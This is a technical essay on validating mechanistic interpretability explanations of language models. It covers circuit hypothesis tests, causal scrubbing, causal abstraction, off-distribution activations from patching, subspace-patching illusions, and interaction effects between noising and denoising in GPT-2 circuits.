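Even with every choice fixed, 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) treated this as a statistical problem in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested six circuits, two in compiled transformers and four that earlier researchers had found in trained ones. Those four were the circuits for IOI and for completing a span of years in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit, and an induction circuit in a two-layer model.

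The *equivalence* test counts how often the circuit does better on the task than the full model. If the two differ only by chance, the circuit should do better on about half of the inputs, and the test accepts anything between 40% and 60%. The *independence* test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score is statistically independent of the full model's score. If the circuit held everything relevant to the task, knowing how well the remainder did on a prompt should not help predict how well the full model did.

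To test for independence, Shi and colleagues computed the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which detects both linear and nonlinear relationships. They shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts many times and recomputed the HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a higher HSIC than the real pairing, and a low p-value counts against the circuit.

Their *minimality* test removes one edge from the circuit and measures how much the score changes. For comparison, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its new edges, which they assumed to be useless. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times. An edge counts as unnecessary if there is good evidence that the score change from removing it does not rank above 90% of the changes from these random removals.

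| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the full model | p-value for independence | Result for minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | None (identical by design) | 1.000 | Passes |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Passes |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | Fails |
| Span of years | 7% | 0.000 | Fails |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |

The main results list the docstring circuit as passing, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness.

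Wang and colleagues had found every head in the IOI circuit to be necessary. The two results are compatible because Shi and colleagues tested edges instead of heads, and removed each edge from an otherwise intact circuit. Their test makes an edge look unnecessary if it only matters when another is missing. Wang and colleagues could remove the other components before testing a head.

None of the four trained circuits passed the equivalence test, but the test doesn't measure the size of the difference between circuit and model. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would outscore it on 0% of them and fail as badly as a circuit that couldn't do the task.

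The independence results need similar caution. The HSIC was 0.001 for both the induction circuit, which passed, and the IOI circuit, which failed. A pass means only that the test didn't detect a relationship, and the induction data came from just 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real effect. The IOI circuit could also fail even if the remainder contains nothing of the mechanism that identifies the indirect object. For example, if GPT-2 gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" regardless of context, both the full model and the remainder will score better when Mary is the right answer, so their scores will be related.

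Comparisons with random circuits were more favourable, and showed that these circuits aren't arbitrary collections of edges. Shi and colleagues built random circuits out of paths from the input to the output. The IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the full model, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random ones that contained 30%.

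Ablating each circuit also did more damage than ablating an equally large random set from outside it. But for IOI and the span of years, ablating the circuit moved the score further from the full model's than ablating the entire model did. This happened when activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to establish the circuit's quality.

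These tests take fairly little compute because they need no search through subsets. The accompanying software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card. The main drawback is that the tests require extra choices, such as how to draw the random circuits and how large to make them.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass these tests even if the researcher is wrong about what its components do, because the tests check only whether the components matter to the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that also tests the researcher's claims about what each component computes. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph, states which component of the model corresponds to each step, and replaces every activation in every way the explanation permits.

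For example, suppose a model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D combines them to find out whether at least one of them is. The third number and a further component, C, supposedly don't matter. To scrub the model on the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher works backwards from D:

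1. D needs a value from A. Any input whose first number is also greater than 3 should do, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. A should depend only on that first number, so the other two numbers that A receives can come from a third input, chosen at random.
3. D also needs a value from B. This comes from a separately chosen input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2), and B's other inputs are again random.
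4. C's activation comes from any input at all.

D then runs on this mixture. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well on average over many such draws as it did before. The score is the percentage of the loss recovered, where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss when the correct labels are shuffled among the inputs.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third checks whether a parenthesis ever closes before its partner opens. The explanation scored 88% when they added a detailed account of the first two heads, 84% when they added one of the third head instead, and 72% when they added both. To test the full hypothesis, they mixed activations from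 up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the roughly 0.57 a model would get by ignoring its input and always giving the same probability. The scrubbed model was confidently wrong on some sequences, and confident errors raise the loss sharply.

For induction heads in a two-layer model, the standard explanation recovered only 35%. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, giving the queries and values access to more of the first layer's output, and treating three first-layer heads separately. This finding agrees with the path patching results on induction heads.

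The method requires a lot of computation because it follows each path through the explanation separately and recomputes a component every time a path reaches it. The work can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. To test a claim that a component tracks a rare property, researchers also have to find other inputs with that property. If the property is continuous, such as a proportion, those inputs must have exactly the same value, even though a close value would often do.

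A good score doesn't prove that the explanation is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't distinguish a component that detects one from a component that detects the other. Scrubbing can even improve the model's performance by breaking up correlations. Suppose two components each add either +1 or −1 of irrelevant noise to an output, always with the same sign. Their sum is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If scrubbing draws them from separate inputs, the variance falls to 2. A hypothesis that wrongly treats the two as unrelated would therefore reduce the noise and get a better score. Ignoring components that inhibit the behaviour can have a similar effect.

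*practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* also objects that the method can't distinguish between hypotheses that give the same output for every input. A reply to that post argues that this isn't true in general. If the explanation breaks quicksort into several steps but the model actually uses mergesort, another sorting algorithm, the replacements at those steps should make the model perform worse. The objection does hold for an explanation that treats the whole algorithm as one step, because there is nothing inside that step to replace.

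One of Redwood Research's authors wrote a few months later that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored near 95%, but he didn't know what to make of much lower scores. In a later review, an author said the method had mainly contributed negative results, which had persuaded the group to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. A commenter replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing. Both accept that the method can work on small, algorithmic models, so they disagree mostly about scale.

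### Testing what a component represents

Causal abstraction also tests the content of an explanation, but it includes swaps that should change the answer. It builds on the interventions that Geiger and colleagues formalised. The researcher proposes an algorithm and matches its variables to components of the model. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and the model and check whether their outputs still agree.

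Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the model outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), the first two numbers add up to 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying the component's activation from the second run into the first should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If the component holds only the first number, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The swap therefore distinguishes between the two accounts of what the component represents, whereas ablating the component would have changed the answer in either case and shown only that the component matters.

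A researcher can repeat this for many input pairs and report how often the model's output matches the prediction. Researchers first used the method on language inference, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* also describes uses in computer vision.

The main drawback is that researchers have to come up with the right algorithm and the right place to look for each variable. Stanford AI Lab points out that if they test the wrong hypotheses, they may miss a structure that is there. The number of possible swaps also grows with the square of the number of inputs, so in practice researchers test a sample.

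Swaps that should change the answer could also make a correct hypothesis fail the test. When a reader suggested adding them to causal scrubbing, a member of Redwood Research replied that this might happen because the swaps push the model far from its normal operation. In the addition example, the component holds 9 while the input still contains 1 and 2. No ordinary input produces that combination. If another part of the model also reads the first two numbers, the output may be neither 12 nor 9.

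## Three meanings of independence between components

In the addition example, the researcher could replace the component's value freely, but the new value conflicted with the inputs. The component was therefore independent of the rest of the model in one sense but not in another. Discussions of patching often run together three assumptions:

- *Separate replacement*: a researcher can set one component to a new value without changing how the others compute.
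- *Compatible values*: the new value, together with the values the other components hold, forms a state the model could reach naturally.
- *Additivity*: the effect of replacing several components is the sum of the effects of replacing each alone.

Components can be replaced separately in every transformer. Whether the values are compatible depends on the prompts and the baseline, and they can be incompatible even when only one component is replaced. Additivity matters only when researchers combine the results of several replacements.

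### What an exact replacement guarantees

Separate replacement holds because overwriting an activation leaves the model's weights unchanged. If overwriting a head's output lowers the logit difference on a prompt from 3 to 2.4, the overwrite caused the entire drop of 0.6, because there is no sampling error and no hidden factor could have contributed.

An exact effect doesn't show that the component is a meaningful unit. A researcher could replace half of a head's output together with every third neuron of an MLP, and the measured effect would be just as exact. Suppose a model uses two quantities, s and t, but one component outputs s + t and another outputs s − t. On one prompt, s is 3 and t is 1, so the components output 4 and 2. On another prompt, both quantities are 5, so the components output 10 and 0. Copying the s + t component's output from the second prompt into the run on the first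 gives 10 and 2. Later layers that recover s and t will get s = 6 and t = 4, which are wrong for both prompts.

### The cross-world assumption in epidemiology

Medical researchers can't replace one variable this way, as one can in software, so they rely on an assumption instead. Suppose they want to know how much knee replacement surgery improves quality of life other than by making people walk faster. They need to know what a patient's quality of life would be after surgery if their walking speed were what it would have been without surgery. This is written Y(1, M(0)), where M(0) is the patient's walking speed without surgery and Y(1, m) is their quality of life with surgery and a walking speed of m. Nobody can observe both M(0) and Y(1, m) for the same patient.

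To estimate the average from separate groups of patients, researchers usually assume *cross-world independence*:

Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), for every m

Here a and a′ are the conditions with and without surgery. Under the assumption, knowing a patient's walking speed without surgery would not help us predict how they would feel with surgery at any given walking speed. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure this.

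*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes how the assumption could fail. In its example, a gene damages the knee, so carriers walk slowly without surgery. An artificial knee fixes this, but the gene also causes bad scarring after the operation, which lowers carriers' quality of life. The patients who would walk slowly without surgery are therefore also the ones who would have a lower quality of life after it. Within either condition, surgery or no surgery, the gene doesn't affect both walking speed and quality of life, so the usual checks for confounding would miss it.

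The direct effect we infer can depend heavily on whether we assume cross-world independence. Suppose that quality of life is either good or poor, and walking speed is either normal or slow. Without surgery, half of the patients walk at normal speed, and half have a good quality of life. With surgery, half have a good quality of life at either speed. If we assume cross-world independence, the direct effect is exactly 0. Without that assumption, the bounds that Andrews and Didelez report allow any value from −0.5 to 0.5, because we can't tell from the data whether the people who would walk slowly without surgery are the same people who would have a good quality of life after surgery at a slow speed.

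According to Andrews and Didelez, Robins and Greenland called the experiment needed to check the assumption a "crossover trial without carryover effects". Researchers would observe a patient under one condition, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same patient under the other condition. This is rarely possible with people but easy with a neural network. In noising, a is the clean prompt, a′ is the corrupted prompt, M is the head's activation and Y is the logit difference. The program computes M(a′) in a run on the corrupted prompt and inserts it into a run on the clean prompt, which gives Y(a, M(a′)) directly.

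This removes the need to estimate something nobody can observe. Any hidden property that affects both the head's corrupted activation and the clean run's response to it is already part of the result. This matters in a transformer because earlier components affect both the patched head and the later layers. In a medical study, a variable that the treatment changes and that affects both the mediator and the outcome would generally break cross-world independence, even if researchers measured it.

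Patching combines activations from two real runs, but the combined state may not occur in any real run. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about circuit testing, describes each run as a world made up of a component and its environment, and patching as moving the component from one world into the environment of another. We can compute exactly what the model does in this mixed state, but we may still learn little from it about what the model does on ordinary prompts.

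### Values that never occur together

Let C be the activation that the researcher replaces, and let R be the activations of components that don't depend on C, such as those in earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. The model recomputes everything that does depend on C, so any conflict starts between C and R. The combinations that occur are

natural runs: P(C = c, R = r)

resample ablation: P(C = c) · P(R = r)

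mean ablation: C is always E[C], and R follows P(R = r)

Resampling uses only values that C actually takes, in their usual proportions, but chooses them independently of R. The resulting combinations of C and R match the natural distribution only if the two are statistically independent, which is unlikely when both are computed from the same prompt. Patching from a similar prompt preserves more of the dependence between them.

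Suppose that components A and B always agree. Both output +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. A later component D computes |A − B| / 2. The researcher ablates B.

| A | B | D | Natural runs | B resampled | B set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
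| −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

D is 0 in every natural run. It is 1/2 in every run under mean ablation, and 1 in half of the runs under resampling. If the model subtracts 10 × D from the logit difference, both methods lower the logit difference by 5 on average, although neither B nor D affects the output through this route in natural runs.

D averages 1/2 if B is fixed at any value between −1 and +1, and more if B is fixed outside that range, so a better constant wouldn't help. Replacing both A and B with activations from the same prompt keeps D at 0, so the effect here comes from testing the components one at a time.

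The ablation correctly shows what would happen if someone deleted B from the model, since D stays at 0 only because B agrees with A. But it would be wrong to conclude that B normally sends information through D. A researcher could catch this error by recording D during the ablation and comparing it with D's natural values.

### When mixed activations leave the natural region

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that mismatches like this are unavoidable for most shapes of data. For example, if a model's natural activations, plotted in two dimensions, fill a disc of radius r, they include the points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the disc's centre. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

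The exception is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or a box in higher dimensions. In a box, each coordinate has the same range whatever values the others take, so any mixture of two points stays inside. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes are the only convex regions with this property, where convex means the region contains the whole line between any two of its points. Regions with gaps can also have it, such as the four points where each coordinate is +1 or −1. The same reasoning applies if each coordinate stands for a whole component.

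The proof shows that some patches leave the region, but not how many. If activations are spread evenly over the disc and the researcher mixes random pairs, about 9% of the results fall outside. A patched state that stays inside a box may still be atypical, because some combinations in the box may be very rare.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move a language model's activations from their natural distribution. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third is a version of *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns directions that represent a proposed variable and patches the activation only along those directions. They compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the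 points in one set must move to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods or findings made with them.

### Harmless and harmful mismatches

A mismatch can't affect the output if later weights map it to zero. If W is the next weight matrix, h the activation and v the change, then Wv = 0 implies that W(h + v) = Wh. A mismatch can also be harmless when later layers use only part of the information in a value. Suppose a component outputs 0.2 on some prompts and 3 on others, and later layers depend only on whether the number is positive. Replacing 0.2 with 3 may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

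The harmful cases activate what Grant and colleagues call *hidden pathways*, parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a small network recognises class A when the sum of three neurons is above 0. The third neuron outputs

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron outputs 0 on all four. A researcher who wants to move activations from class B to class A might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now classifies it as A. But the whole score of 0.5 comes from the third neuron, which contributes nothing when the network classifies a natural A.

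Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, and the network no longer classified it as A. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural state had caused the change. But the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint between the two A activations, which the network never naturally produces either, so the test is less clear than it seems.

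An altered state can also appear harmless in one context but change the network's prediction in another. In an extended version of this network, another signal can push the prediction towards a third class, C. After the intervention, the network predicts C when this signal exceeds 0.75, whereas in natural runs the signal must be at least 1. If a researcher tested the intervention only with signals below 0.75, it would appear to work perfectly. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting any shift in the activations that affects later layers.

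Whether a mismatch is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. Activating a hidden pathway matters little if the claim is that adding a vector can change the answer, but it undermines the claim that the model normally reaches the answer this way.

To reduce mismatches in DAS, Grant and colleagues add a term to its training loss. For each patched activation ĥ, they average natural activations that have the variable values the patch is supposed to produce, and call this average h*. The extra term is

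½ × (distance between ĥ and h*)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of ĥ and h*)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, training with only a modified version of the term reduced the earth mover's distance to 0.007, from 0.032 with ordinary DAS. Both methods had the intended effect in more than 99% of cases. Training with the modified term also gave better results on classes left out of training.

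The extra term penalises both harmless and harmful mismatches. Being close to natural activations also doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. An average of natural activations may be unnatural, like the midpoint in the example. The method also needs a direction to train, so it can't help when a researcher replaces a whole head.

### Patching one direction inside a component

Incompatible values can also arise within a single component, when researchers patch one direction of its activation and leave the rest unchanged. If **v** is a vector of length 1, h the original activation and h′ the activation from the other prompt, the patched activation is

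h + (h′ · **v** − h · **v**) **v**

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a subspace can have exactly the expected effect through a direction the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it never varies naturally but would affect the output if it did. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

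If x = 1 and we patch from x = 5 along the direction that gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch takes the difference between the inputs in h₁, which the network ignores, and writes half of it into h₂, which is normally always 0. This change could be mistaken for proof that the direction carries x. Copying both h₁ and h₂ in full would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

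Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used DAS to find a direction that represents which name comes first, both in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task, and in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched it between prompts with the names in opposite orders. The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the MLP's output.

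| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name mover heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
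| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model now scores the other name higher on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the original answer. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues consider the stream safer for such experiments because everything that earlier layers write at that position must pass through it, so none of it can bypass the patch.

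They call the MLP result an *interpretability illusion* and expect it to be common in MLP layers between two communicating components. Even after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could find a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the MLP learned to use it.

### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They see these results as reflecting how networks spread information over many neurons. Nothing keeps natural activations from varying along directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that follows natural variation will usually have a component along some of them.

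Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good explanations. In the three-value network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries x. Removing the ignored part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along this vector from x = 5 into x = 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original change, so by this test even h₃ would count as an illusion.

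That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the output 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this network, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the discrepancy larger. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test still can't distinguish between directions. This is because the network has a single output, so whatever remains of any direction is parallel to the output weights. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this limitation.

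Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these prompts right, but the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that consistently removes almost half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

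Makelov and colleagues also report the illusion for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching a learned direction can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection here, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and may only have learned to produce the other fact's answer. Makelov and colleagues tested the IOI directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so those directions don't have this problem.

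The two groups agree that patching the learned direction in the MLP changes the output, but disagree about what this shows. Patching the whole activation is more relevant to whether the MLP normally carries the order of the names, because it gives the MLP a complete set of values from a real prompt. That patch doesn't shift the output towards the other name. Patching the learned direction shows only that someone could steer the model through this layer.

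Wu and colleagues' own experiments on IOI also show that results depend heavily on the unit a researcher replaces. They looked for the order of the names in the output of layer 8's attention heads. A direction learned across all the heads switched about 48% of answers, but directions learned in single heads switched none. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, two of the S-inhibition heads, mattered most, but as a pair they switched fewer than 20%. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time with this measure would therefore have found no effect in any of them, although counting switched answers can hide smaller contributions.

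## Whether the effects of components add up

In Wu and colleagues' results, no single head of layer 8 switched any answers, so adding up the heads' effects would have predicted no switches. But a direction across all of the heads switched nearly half of the answers. Additivity can also fail with only two components, and with a finer measure than a count of switched answers.

Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The model's output could be the AND of A and B, which is 1 only if both are 1, or their OR, which is 1 if at least one is. It could also be additive, for example half of A plus half of B.

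| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only one of them clean | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Output with both clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of noising A alone | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Effect of denoising A alone | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Noising A alone plus noising B alone | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A alone plus denoising B alone | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of patching both together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

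Noising A turns off the AND gate, which needs both inputs, but doesn't affect the OR gate, because B is still on. Denoising A leaves the AND gate off, because B is still off, but turns on the OR gate. Noising and denoising agree only in the additive case, which is also the only case where the effect of patching both components equals the sum of the effects of patching each one separately.

A joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects is evidence of an AND gate under noising, but of an OR gate under denoising. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, AND-like structures can arise in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like structures when several heads do the same job in parallel.

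### Which gates a search can find

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use these structures in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* to work out what a circuit search will miss. Both noising and denoising recover every edge into an ADDER gate, their name for the additive structure. Noising also recovers every edge into an AND gate but misses some edges into an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

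Some search methods miss more than others. With noising, ACDC and learned masks find only one of the two edges into an OR gate, and EAP finds neither. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by adapting Conmy and colleagues' one-layer transformer to compute each gate in turn.

Most searches use noising, so Chen and colleagues propose running each method with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They checked these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

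The labels also made some sense given the known circuit. AND gates mostly combined heads from different groups, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head that both feed an induction head. OR gates mostly combined heads from the same group, which could substitute for one another.

But the labels depend on how many edges the researcher lets each search keep. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, edges that belong to ADDER gates are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits the same size, a reasonable convention that isn't derived from the model. The proportions of the gates also varied with the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three kinds of edge, while EAP and edge pruning found far fewer OR edges. None of the three gates describes a component that cancels another, as in "A and not B".

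Ablating the combined circuits damaged GPT-2 small more than ablating circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. At 1,000 edges on IOI, pairs of combined circuits found by edge pruning differed by about 90 fewer edges on average than pairs found by noising alone. Faithfulness hardly changed, however, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to show that their circuits are better. Their analysis predicts this small change, because a second edge into an OR gate adds nothing to faithfulness.

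### The difference between noising and denoising

Real activations are vectors that can change by any amount, so few components will behave exactly like one of these gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, provide a measure that works for all of them. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. As before, Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt when component M has its corrupted activation. Then

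noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The *interaction effect* is the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the other components. It is 1 for each input of the AND gate, −1 for each input of the OR gate, and 0 in the additive case. In the invented patching example, denoising a head raised the logit difference by 1.8, while noising the head lowered it by 0.6. The interaction effect is 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2, so the head has a smaller effect when the rest of the model has clean activations.

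Vaidyanathan and colleagues use terms from causal mediation analysis, calling the noising effect the *natural indirect effect* and the denoising effect the *pure indirect effect*. In their view, denoising measures what flows through the component alone, because everything that bypasses it stays corrupted, and noising measures this plus the interaction.

"Pure" is a slightly misleading word here, because a denoising effect also depends on the other components. They have the values they take on one particular corrupted prompt, and a different prompt could give a different effect. The equation can equally be read to mean that denoising leaves out an interaction that noising includes. Neither direction measures a component's importance independently of the other components.

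The noising result can be correct even when components interact, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the component's own share of the behaviour and add it to the shares of others.

### When the interaction disappears

Interaction can arise for any component in a transformer because the residual stream always carries information around it. For a head, this bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the bypass, and Ψ(z) the final output as a function of the stream z that the component writes to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

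interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the greatest curvature of Ψ)

The matrix H̄ holds the second derivatives of Ψ, which describe how its slope changes, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs (clean, corrupted, and the two mixtures). The greatest curvature is the largest second derivative in any direction within that parallelogram.

We can check the formula on the two-block network from earlier, in which f₁ doubles its input and f₂ squares its input. The network's output is z + z², where z is y₀ plus the output of f₁. Noising f₁ lowered the output by 10. Denoising f₁ raises z from 0 to 2, which raises the output from 0 to 6, so the interaction is 10 − 6 = 4. The formula also gives 4, because the second derivative of z + z² is 2, the output of f₁ changes by 2, and y₀ changes by 1.

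The interaction is small if either the component or everything around it barely changes between the prompts, or if the rest of the model responds almost linearly over the range of those changes. It is exactly zero whenever changing the component has the same effect regardless of the bypass's value. It can also be zero by accident, when curvature in one part of the region cancels curvature in another.

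To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. The average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same.

### How far the rankings disagree

If interactions were small, noising and denoising would rank a model's heads in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings on several tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

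| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Span of years | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, ABC prompts | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, ABC prompts | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Span of years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement is closest when the prompts are most alike, as in the verb task, where only one word changes between singular and plural. This also helps explain why Vig and colleagues assumed there was no interaction. Their prompts differed by one pronoun, and they found nearly equal effects in both directions.

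The lowest figures may exaggerate the practical problem. A correlation over all heads gives as much weight to the order of the many heads with almost no effect as to the order of the few important ones. On IOI, though, the heads at the top of the ranking change places as well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with an ABC prompt as the corrupted one in each pair. These are some of the average effects on the logit difference:

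| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

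Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks 12th under noising. Head 9.6, a name mover head, falls from 2nd under denoising to 142nd under noising, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that it hurts the task.

The nine heads that detect the repeated name (duplicate token, induction and previous token heads) show the opposite pattern. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high, at 19th. The ABC prompts probably account for much of this difference, since restoring the signal that a name repeats can't help much when "Mary" isn't in the text.

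Swapping the names instead brings the rankings close together, but noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, even though it ranks one of them, head 5.5, second with ABC prompts. Making the prompts more alike therefore reduced the interaction partly by hiding heads that matter. The effects averaged in the table also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the average effect.

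### Patching sets of components

Scores for single components say even less about what happens when a researcher ablates many at once, as in a faithfulness test. For two components,

effect of ablating A and B = effect of A + effect of B + x(A, B)

where x(A, B) is the *cross-component interaction*. For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of all the single noising effects, plus one such term for every pair, every group of three, and so on up to the whole set. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 of these terms. Three components have four, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have far too many to measure. Each single noising effect also contains that component's own interaction with the rest of the model.

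The two kinds of interaction have opposite signs for the same structure, which makes them easy to confuse.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Single-component interaction (noising minus denoising) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Cross-component interaction (joint effect minus the sum) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

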